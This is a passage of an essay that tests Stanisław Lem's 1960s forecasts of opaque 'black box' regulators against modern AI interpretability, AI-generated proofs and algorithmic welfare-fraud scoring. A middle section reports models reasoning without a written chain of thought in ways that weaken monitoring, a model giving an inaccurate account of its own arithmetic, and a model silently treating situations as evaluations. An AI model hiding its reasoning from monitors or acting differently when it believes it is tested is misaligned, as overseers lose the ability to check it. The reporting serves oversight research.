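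The other half of the verdict, about society, has lasted better. Lem did not foresee that computers would spread as consumer goods and office equipment. Majewski thinks the subject repelled him, and that he lost interest in computers once business and popular culture had taken them up. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski was surprised that the book never describes how the people of the future would spend an ordinary day. "Cybernetic sociology", the science Lem wanted in place of the ruling machine, never became the established way to study societies. Engineers also didn't find their learning machines in living cells or biochemistry, two of the places Lem had told them to look.

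Other readers have reached the opposite verdict. Brown's case for Lem rests on exactly the machines that Majewski could not take into account. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, hold that Lem foresaw information technology better than most scientific experts. However, they draw on his stories as well as his theory, and dozens of stories offer many more chances of a correct forecast than the single chapter on which critics judge him.

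Majewski exempts the end of the chapter from his criticism. There Lem discusses the paradoxes of thinking machines and the supervisors who control them in name only. Majewski finds Lem's summary of the conceptual problems still useful, and he quotes at length the passage in which people learn to follow a machine's advice. He suggests that the French philosopher Michel Foucault would have appreciated the passage because Lem was describing power that nobody holds.

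### Electrocracy and the planned economy

Majewski quickly dismisses electrocracy. In his reading, Lem admits that the model breaks down once it treats a society as a predictable system. A strictly rational ruler has to govern irrational people and account for a practically infinite number of variables, which soon leads to disaster. Majewski finds it hard not to think of a centrally planned economy, though he doubts Lem intended the comparison this time.

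Lem's economic ruler does resemble communist central planning. It always acts on partial knowledge, may receive contradictory instructions, and has a motive to keep its measures secret, all of which anyone who lived in communist Poland would have recognised. But the comparison fits the machine's early years better than its later ones. Lem writes that the regulator may first lead the country into terrible crises "and then gradually pull it out from them" (page 103). In his example of the birth rate, it has already achieved balance, and the trouble comes from what it will do to preserve that balance. The machine also isn't strictly rational in the sense of following fixed rules, because it works with probabilities and learns from its mistakes. The failure of central planning therefore supports Lem's warning about partial knowledge, but is poor evidence for his stranger warning about a regulator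 that succeeds.

It is harder to say whether Lem had Poland in mind. He sets the whole discussion in the capitalist world. The steel mill has private owners, the machine surpasses "all the economists of capitalism put together" (page 104), and the only politician in these pages is an American president. He may not have been thinking about his own country, or he may have known what a censor would allow. Okołowski says that Lem's indirect way of writing kept the censors from noticing the criticism of the present in his fiction. He also says that *Dialogues* had analysed political systems, including the Stalinist one, and that readers in Poland ignored this. Given that record, Lem may well have expected some readers to apply the discussion to Poland themselves.

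### Frelik and the missing politics

Paweł Frelik (2013) argues more broadly, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae as Impossible Utopia*, that the book's "complete lack of attention" to the social, economic and political setting of technology severely compromises it. He finds the omission odd because Lem attends to politics in most of his other writing. Majewski largely agrees, describing the book as suspended in a "social vacuum". He offers two explanations. A forecast about society would have brought Lem into conflict with the official ideology, and Lem probably thought technology was easier to predict than society because the laws of physics constrain it.

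"Complete" is wrong for the pages on regulators, though the accusation may well be fair for much of the book. Lem's objection to Beer's board of owners was already about dismissals and wage cuts, and on page 102 he compares two machines. One looks after only the steel mill, and the other also takes account of its workers and perhaps even its competitors. The first, he writes, "will be a more efficient producer than the second". He does not say so, but in a competitive market the owners would therefore have a reason to buy the first. On page 104 he adds that the conflict between automating industry and reducing unemployment would call for, among other things, a retraining programme paid for by the state or by capital. He also uses private ownership as his example of something a society may put beyond the regulator's control.

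Lem's most political remark concerns the advisory body, which can apply the safety brake. He finds it "highly unclear" whose interests its members would represent (page 105), and he thinks that in the United States of his day they would block free health care and pensions. He compares President Kennedy, who had proposed such a reform, to the black box, and the resistance that stopped him to the brake. The example is a little garbled, since the country had had public pensions since the 1930s. But Lem makes a good point that the people who can stop the machine may do so to protect themselves from a change that would help the public. The usual picture of human oversight assumes they would be protecting the public from the machine.

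Lem drops the thought at once, and two sentences later he is describing how the machine would get round a veto. He does not ask who would appoint the advisers, pay for the machine or write its axioms. On page 103 he says that "we have placed" the regulator on the throne of economic power, and this "we" hides the political struggle that would surely come first. He also assumes that the machine's workings are unknown because they are complicated or because nobody needs to find out. The chapter includes no company that could explain its system but prefers to keep it secret, although real companies can have strong reasons to do so.

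Lem conceded something similar in the 1965 debate. He said that the book assumes "maximally rational" people and cultures, that history offers few examples of either, and that he had turned the exceptions into a norm. Critics would be wrong to say that he left politics out of these pages, but they could fairly say that he raised the right questions and dropped them after a sentence or two.

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, later used Lem for the kind of criticism that Frelik found missing. In "The rise of data and the death of politics", published in *The Guardian* in July 2014, he criticized "algorithmic regulation", a proposal to govern by constant measurement and automatic adjustment, much as a spam filter adapts to new kinds of spam. Morozov objected that such a system manages the effects of social problems without addressing their causes, and that technology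 companies and officials would end up making the decisions. He supported his objection with Lem's sentence that a society cannot give up the burden of deciding its own fate.

Morozov thus reads Lem as an opponent of technocracy, fifty years after Kołakowski had portrayed him as its ideologist. Morozov is the better reader on electrocracy, though he adds his own worry about the people who would own the data and run the system. Lem's reason for that sentence was that a society's goals and its machine's could drift apart, which could happen even if nobody profited from the machine.

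## Whether today's AI is opaque in the way Lem described

The companies that build AI now describe their products in terms close to Lem's. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of the team that studies the inner workings of the company's Claude models, opens with the "surprising fact" about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". An IBM web page on explainable AI says that even the engineers who create such algorithms cannot explain exactly what happens inside them.

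Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, quote the IBM page skeptically. They think that critics of AI adopted the term "black box" from cybernetics without asking whether it fits, and that people who develop methods of explanation have a reason to keep AI seeming mysterious. Lem's use of the same term is weak evidence that he was right, since he also took it from cybernetics. Stronger evidence would be that people fail to understand these machines for the reasons he gave.

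### The jumper and the centipede

Lem's main model for the black box is a person who can jump a ditch but can't write down the mechanics. He explains on page 96 that writing them down would mean translating the wordless activity of nerves and chemistry into symbols, and the parts of the brain that control the jump don't handle symbols. Lem wanted the intelligence amplifier to skip this translation and act "naïvely", as the jumper does.

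Lem uses the story of a centipede that starved while working out how it walked to show that people can say in two or three words what a black box does ("centipedes walk", "cats catch mice") and still have no idea how it does it (page 97). In the story, trying to understand the walking also disrupts it. This doesn't apply to AI, since researchers can copy the numbers inside a running network without disturbing it.

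Both comparisons make the ignorance look harmless. They suit the reason Lem gives on page 97, that nobody needs to know the workings, and not the one on page 103, that nobody can. He still holds the milder view on page 99, where he writes that if people want to understand their own brains, they must gain the knowledge themselves. (He also writes on page 103 that nobody knows a black box's inner states "by definition", which only means that a device somebody understood would no longer deserve the name.)

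The two reasons imply different outcomes for a serious attempt to understand the machine. It should succeed if people had just never tried, and fail, however long it lasts, if they can't understand it. Researchers have since made the attempt, and the reason on page 97 already looks doubtful, because developers and governments badly want to know how large AI models work and still know only part of the answer.

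### How training produces opacity

Learned opacity is the difficulty of understanding a system whose behaviour came from training and not from written rules. Early AI programs mostly lacked it. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, applied rules that people had written, and a doctor could ask it for its reasoning. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, contrast such programs with most machine-learning models, which nobody can interpret directly. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

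A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes on the result. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and no engineer chooses their final values. Usually, a training program starts with random values, feeds the network an example and compares the output with the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with more examples.

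A network with nine parameters is small enough to explain completely. It computes "exclusive-or", which means that its output should be 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs *x* and *y* go to two intermediate units, A and B, which replace any negative result with zero:

A = max(0, *x* + *y*)

B = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = A − 2B

Each of the three formulas has two weights and one constant, although constants equal to zero are left out. The parameters are 1, 1, 0 for A; 1, 1, −1 for B; and 1, −2, 0 for the output.

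| *x* | *y* | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A counts how many inputs are 1. B stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case the output subtracts two from A's count, leaving zero. This fully explains how the network works.

Training could have found the −2 without anyone having that explanation in mind. Suppose the other eight parameters are already right but this one is −1.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. A standard training rule changes the weight to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the weight to −1.6, which lowers the output to 0.4. The next step moves the weight to −1.68 and the output to 0.32. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten steps only about 0.05 is left. Real training would adjust all nine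 parameters together, but it would still only calculate errors and correct for them, without using any description of what the units are for.

The nine numbers define the network's behaviour exactly, but they don't include the sentence about counting. A person has to find that sentence, and another list might need a different one. The parameters 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 give the same four answers by another method, in which one unit responds when only *x* is 1 and the other when only *y* is. Testing with only zeros and ones can't distinguish the two networks, but with the inputs 2 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Even a machine this small is subject to a philosopher's worry about the black box, that its past record doesn't settle what it will do in a new situation.

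Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take roughly a thousand years, and the largest models have trillions. Parameters are also hard to interpret individually. The −2 above makes sense only together with the other parameters, and in a large model a single parameter can affect many outputs, none of which an engineer assigned to it.

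Read strictly, Lem's first claim, that the designer would not know the mathematical function connecting inputs with outputs, is therefore false of today's AI. The developers of a trained model have this function, including the exact value of every parameter, and can compute any output from it. But they lack a description that a person can understand and use to predict what the model will do, so Lem was right in the ordinary sense of knowing how something works.

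Lem came close to drawing the distinction himself. On page 98 he grants that one could represent the actions of a brain or a society in symbols, but thinks that this "would not mean a lot", because such systems may behave differently when the same situation returns. Chatbots often do so too, because the software usually picks each word or piece of a word at random, in proportion to probabilities the network calculates. An operator who switches off the random choice gets nearly the same answer every time but understands the model no better. Lem was wrong to tie opacity to unpredictable variation, since a repeatable function can also be opaque.

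### Right about perceptrons, wrong about chemistry

Lem thought that people could construct a black box "without any prior designs, calculations, or algorithms" (page 98). Modern AI developers design a great deal, including how many layers a network has, how its units connect, what data it learns from and how the training program corrects it. Offert and Dhaliwal stress this design work when they reject the slogan that AI models are black boxes. They argue that new models build on a long history of earlier architectures and often contain parts of earlier models or even whole ones. But they concede that nobody can easily infer from a network's weights what it does. Lem remarks on page 97 that an engineer creates a bridge twice, first on paper and then in reality. AI developers work out the training method on paper first, but not the skills that result from it.

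Lem's best technical judgement concerned perceptrons, the early neural networks that recognised letters and digits. Brown quotes page 142, where Lem notes that their units have random connections and that "a relatively simple algorithm" controls their learning. Lem hopes that later perceptrons may help people understand intuition. It is still fair to summarise neural networks as complicated machines produced by a simple learning rule.

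The perceptrons of Lem's time were much weaker than that summary suggests. The standard design of their inventor, the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, trained only the last set of connections and left the earlier, random ones unchanged. A single trained unit that outputs 1 when its total exceeds a threshold cannot even compute exclusive-or. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so the threshold can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The nine-parameter network can compute exclusive-or because it has a layer in between, and methods for training such layers came into wide use only in the 1980s. Lem also did not present perceptrons as the way to build the black box. They appear more than forty pages later, in a discussion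 of how to model the mind.

Lem mostly chose badly when he suggested materials for the black box. Besides the iron-fed ciliates, living cells and biochemistry, he proposed certain colloids, or a mixture of solutions with an electric current running through it, in which solids would form and change the liquid's conductivity (page 95). The learning machines that succeeded are programs running on silicon chips. A generous reader could count the chips as "molecular engineering of the solid body", which is also on his list, but Lem wanted a material that was itself complex enough to regulate things. In a trained network the complexity is in the parameters, which developers can move to a different kind of chip without much effect on the behaviour. Lem reports with some regret that many cyberneticists of the 1960s preferred to stay with electronic parts, but they were right about the hardware.

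Lem also dismissed one promising idea too quickly when he ruled out a technical repetition of evolution as too slow (page 99). Training resembles evolution in that a long series of small changes produces a working system that nobody planned in detail. But evolution relies on random changes and keeps those that help, while a training program calculates which way each parameter should move. For billions of parameters, this saves an enormous amount of searching. Lem was probably right that a literal copy of evolution would be too slow. He seems to have expected some shortcut, since he guessed on page 92 that cybernetics might catch up with evolution in a hundred or a thousand years, but he could not say what it would be.

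Lem's regulator also learns from its mistakes while it is at work (page 103), which is half right for today's language models. They do learn from mistakes, but mostly before anybody uses them. Developers usually leave a model's parameters alone after releasing it, so in use it adapts only to the text in front of it, and more lasting corrections require another round of training.

### Machines that can answer questions

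Lem did not expect the black box to describe its work in words. The amplifier would not have to "verbalize anything" (page 96), and a manager could not expect a regulator to answer questions at every stage of a decision (page 102). Language models do answer questions, including questions about their own decisions. Many write out their working before they answer, in what developers call a "chain of thought". A reader who took these texts at face value would find the most capable machines of 2024 and 2025 among the easiest to follow.

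The texts are not always accurate, though. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Lem's jumper could make the same mistake after a course in mechanics, by giving a correct textbook account of jumping that has little to do with what the nerves did. Anthropic also reported some evidence on the other side in October of that year, finding that language models can introspect on their internal states. A model's explanation may therefore be worth something, but a listener cannot assume that it describes the real process.

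More of the process now takes place without any text. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the warning, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

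One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematical problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?").

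*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study with a wider range of tasks, estimates that the tasks Astra solves half the time without a chain of thought (CoT) are most likely 15 to 40 minutes long. The uncertainty is large, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same group's earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

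Lem's silent amplifier poorly described the chatbots that wrote out every step, but it describes their successors somewhat better. The newer models still have to write out steps when a problem is long enough. Lem had not foreseen this written reasoning, which weakened his case, but it has become a less complete guide to what the models do.

### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model without relying on what the model writes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible and that the models were inscrutable "black boxes". He says Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, made one of the first systematic attempts to open them and understand all their pieces.

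Two of the leading teams have since given up complete explanation as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced the change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cited a case in which researchers at Anthropic wanted to influence whether a Claude model treated a situation as a test. A crude method, pushing the model's internal numbers in one chosen direction, worked better than more complex techniques.

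Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is unwritten reasoning, which also worries the institute in London. If people can learn less from a model's text, they have to inspect its internal activity. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating the activity into words is going better. Anthropic already uses such translations for some of its monitoring but does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence.

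*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one translator works. Part of a language model's state is a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model is trained to turn this list into a passage of English, and a second copy, which receives only the passage, is trained to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so a passage that leaves out important information tends to score badly.

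This is almost exactly the translation from wordless activity into symbols that Lem wanted his amplifier to do without. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method and found cases in which Claude took a situation for an evaluation and did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods because nothing in the training directly rewards a true or even a readable explanation. The translators are also large trained networks, so using one to understand another does not remove the opacity.

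Other tools rely less on a second network. The "Jacobian lens" reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It works out how small changes at that point would affect what comes later, averaged over many passages of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask colleagues to treat the result like a preliminary one shared at a lab meeting. Anthropic has also reported a kind of mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output.

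The most optimistic view comes from Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He rejects an opinion he had helped to establish, that researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it. Researchers had found single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks without enough neurons pack unrelated concepts together.

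Cammarata thinks this was mostly a misreading. He argues that a neuron usually starts with one function and later gains related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In 2023, an OpenAI project he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He tentatively estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

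If Cammarata is right, page 103 of *Summa Technologiae* will look much too pessimistic. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Even if we knew each neuron's job, we would still have a good deal to explain. In the nine-parameter network, someone could correctly label A "counts the ones" and B "both are on" but, without knowing that the output subtracts B twice, could not say what the network computes. A large model contains far more of these connections. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's account of its tracing work, says that both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before they could handle the thousands of words in a modern chain of thought.

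Mattioli and colleagues recall that the philosopher N. R. Hanson divided the life of a scientific theory into a black-box stage, a gray-box stage in which people can make out some of the structure, and a glass-box stage. Large AI models have probably reached the gray-box stage, which doesn't fit either of Lem's reasons very well. People need the knowledge and have to work hard for it, contrary to page 97, and they get some of it, contrary to page 103. Lem may still prove right about the largest machines if models grow more complicated faster than the tools for understanding them improve.

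### Results that people can check

Lem wrote that people would not need to understand the amplifier because they would obtain "the only thing that is of importance to us: results" (page 96). Some results can be understood even when the machine that produced them cannot. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open for more than fifteen years. A research system running a non-public Anthropic model produced the proof, according to the company's paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

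The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. According to the conjecture, if the value varies noticeably across inputs, at least one variable must have a fair amount of influence, however many variables there are. The minimum influence depends only on the polynomial's degree *d*, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. PSI's proof gives a minimum of roughly 1/*d*⁶.

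Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who posed the problem, explains why it matters in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can look for an influential variable in this polynomial, read that bit of the input, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then predict what the quantum algorithm would very likely answer. For most inputs, this takes only polynomially more readings than the quantum algorithm needs, so quantum computers have no exponential advantage in the number of readings on yes-or-no questions about random data.

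People can judge the proof without looking inside the Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a formal argument, has certified it. Human experts have also worked through and understood it, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an exposition for other mathematicians. When Aaronson announced the proof, he did not yet understand it but trusted it because of the certificate and the experts.

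A month earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to him and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness". Lean had certified that proof too, which establishes that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why. By November they had done so for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

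On pages 97 and 98, Lem contrasts formal proofs with black boxes. He counts proofs as algorithms because every step is explicit and anyone can repeat it, and he adds that a proof, unlike a bridge, will never collapse. An opaque machine has now produced a formal proof, the most transparent kind of object he could think of. This supports his recommendation on page 111 that scientists use black boxes to explore difficult questions, and it makes the ignorance he described less worrying in mathematics than he had reason to expect.

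Proof checking helps much less with the regulators Lem was worried about. Unlike the correctness of a proof, the merit of an order to close a steel mill depends on what workers, customers and competitors do next, and no program like Lean can check that in advance.

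## Whether opaque machines came to govern

Lem's discussion of a ruling machine starts with a single factory. Stafford Beer had planned a "homeostatic corporation", in which an electronic "brain" would run a steel mill much as a body regulates itself, reorganising it whenever the price of ore, the supply of labour or the demand for steel changed. Some experts objected that the plan lacked "religion", because a living organism has no standard of value except survival. Lem develops this objection on page 101. If the world stopped needing steel, a mill built to survive might convert itself to plastics, and Beer's plan gave no grounds for deciding whether it should do so, or whether it should be allowed to destroy its competitors in the meantime.

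Lem then extended his argument from the mill to the whole economy. He argued that a regulator that also looked after workers would produce less efficiently, that the efficient regulators might ruin one another, and that people would then set a ruling machine over them all. By December 2026, companies had built regulators for single plants, the expected war between regulators had mostly turned into something else, and nobody had built the ruling machine.

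### Regulators for single plants

Google's data centres contain something close to Beer's "brain". Google and its subsidiary DeepMind first used neural networks to recommend cooling settings to the operators, and in 2018 they let the system adjust the cooling itself. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy each combination of settings would use, and chooses the one that would use the least while staying within safety limits. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent. The system is a learned regulator of an industrial plant, like the one Lem described on page 97, and the operators can take back control at any time. But its goal is so narrow that Lem's moral questions hardly arise.

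They do come up where software manages people. Lem expected a regulator to dismiss workers whenever efficiency required it. In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said that the company's warehouse system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although supervisors could override them. Lawmakers have since tried to make such systems account for workers' interests. European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive under which only a human may close the account of a delivery rider or other platform worker. In Lem's terms, a regulator that must refer such decisions to a human manager no longer fully regulates itself (page 102).

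In 1971 Salvador Allende's government invited Beer to Chile to help manage the industries it was nationalising. His Project Cybersyn connected factories to the capital by telex, and a statistical program checked figures such as output and absenteeism for unusual changes. The program alerted the plant's managers first, and informed the level above only if they failed to solve the problem in time. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete. Beer had put people at every level where Lem's example has a machine, so we can learn little from Cybersyn about what a ruling machine would do.

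Today's nearest equivalent to a machine set over other machines may be the circuit breaker on American stock exchanges. It normally stops all trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and much of the trading it interrupts is automatic. Lem thought that only a very complex regulator could cope with a very complex system (page 99). The circuit breaker follows one published rule, which is enough because it only has to halt the market and does not have to run it.

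### Fraud scores and false debts

Governments did use opaque software to help make decisions about many people, though they usually gave it a smaller role than Lem imagined. The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to give each application for childcare allowance a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score. The system was therefore opaque to the officials who used it, whether or not its builders understood it.

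Officials, not the score alone, determined who was legally a fraudster, under rules so strict that a parent who could not prove one small payment might have to return a whole year's allowance. Other families came under suspicion without any model being involved, because investigators distrusted their childcare agency. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An opaque machine contributed to this disaster, but the same scores would have done far less damage under a more lenient law.

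Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and called in some of those with the highest scores for investigation. The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 characteristics, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees combined the characteristics in so many ways that the same one could raise one person's score and lower another's. Although the model was much smaller than a chatbot, its training made it opaque in the way Lem's forecast requires.

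Outsiders still managed to study it. Rotterdam gave its code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired*, who also obtained the trained model. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), they varied one characteristic of an invented person at a time and recorded how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Experts who reviewed the model for them thought it did little better than chance. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own auditors criticised it.

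Amsterdam then tried to do better, as *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described in June 2025. Its model, Smart Check, was to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The developers chose 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and age. They used an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the results:

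score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *x*₁ might be the value of an applicant's assets, and the curve *f*₁ gives the points that this value contributes. Such models can also include terms for pairs of characteristics. Training still determines the shape of the curves, but anybody can plot them and see why an applicant scored highly.

An early version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migrant background. The developers gave some training examples more weight than others, and in tests the bias largely disappeared. When they tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch citizens, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city gave up the project. Lem treated not knowing how the machine works as the underlying problem, but the Amsterdam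 developers could read their model and still could not predict whom it would treat unfairly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did greater harm with a simple rule. Between 2015 and 2019 the government divided the yearly income in people's tax records by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Their tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to owe the government money.

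Robodebt's program was not trained on data. People could not tell how it had calculated their debts because the letters they received did not properly explain this, and they had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from years before. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law, and that the proposal put to the cabinet left this out. Robodebt is therefore evidence against the idea that the danger begins with machines nobody understands.

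### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania seemed to go further than any of these governments. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, software with the face of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Choosing which companies get state contracts is real economic power, though much less than Lem's ruler would have. Diella's first speech to parliament was more modest, describing the avatar as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). A decree of 19 September makes Rama himself responsible for the "virtual ministry", as the journalist Kayser-Bril points out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

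A year later there was little sign that Diella had decided anything. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker and that nobody outside knew whether Diella had been trained as an independent system. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described Diella's work on tenders as a plan. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee the bidding. Prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders in favour of a criminal group. The investigation was continuing, and the contract for Diella was not under suspicion.

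The timetable is also unclear. In Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, the economy minister promises that the use of AI in procurement will begin "within the autumn". An undated government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. In November the news site 24 Orë reported that Rama aimed to have the procurement process run entirely by AI.

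On 17 November Rama presented a new system in which a central body will buy on behalf of ministries. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI will analyse the risk, and Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026), written for the public broadcaster, reports that a second virtual assistant called Gjoni will soon join Diella. But the government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, promises that technology will support every stage while humans will still make the decisions. That is Lem's recommendation almost word for word, and it is hard to reconcile with a process run entirely by AI.

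Earlier AI politicians had achieved even less. Kayser-Bril recalls that a British candidate who promised to follow an AI tool won 99 votes, and that the Romanian government staged a live "dialogue" with its AI adviser, Ion. He takes Diella more seriously because it could be useful to corrupt officials. Someone who alters the code or training data of a system that outsiders cannot audit could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. In Lem's story, honest people cannot find out what the machine is doing, whereas Kayser-Bril worries about dishonest people who would prefer that nobody could find out.

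### Secrecy and ownership

Longo and Kudina (2026) explain in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* that the term "black box" often covers two complaints: people do not know how a system works, and its opacity keeps the public from scrutinising it. Publishing the code would not necessarily resolve either, because most people could not understand it. People can also learn to deal with a system that remains closed to them. Ride-hailing drivers, for instance, have found ways to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Longo and Kudina conclude that the public should focus less on finding political meaning hidden in the code and more on how people judge and contest what a system does.

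Their distinction helps to classify the cases, though they probably understate the importance of access. Rotterdam's welfare recipients could have contested their treatment much sooner if they had known which characteristics raised their scores. They learned this from journalists, who needed access to the model to find out.

Lem wrote almost entirely about the first complaint. He saw the danger of secret government, but in his example the machine conceals a measure to lower the birth rate because the measure works only if nobody knows about it. Real officials have kept systems secret for their own reasons. The Dutch government refused to disclose the risk model of SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to look for fraud, because it said people might adapt their behaviour to the model. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because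 neither the judges nor the people affected could check how the system worked. The judges could not verify the government's account of what kind of model it used.

A program can be opaque because a company profits from keeping it secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its maker treated the formula as a trade secret. Defendants therefore can't see how their scores are calculated, even if the formula is simple enough to fit on a page. Frelik's complaint about the missing politics has held up best on this point, since Lem's chapter includes no owner with something to hide.

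No single ruler has appeared either. Tax offices, cities, landlords and retailers each run their own systems, many bought or rented from private suppliers, and nobody coordinates the whole. Lem mentions on page 108 that a society could introduce "cybernetic rulers" gradually, in various domains, and grant them "limited yet extensive power". This fits the record much better than the Black Box he imagines ruling the economy, but he does not develop the idea. He could have asked who is responsible when several limited systems affect the same person, for example when one agency's score prompts another to investigate.

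### Price wars that did not come

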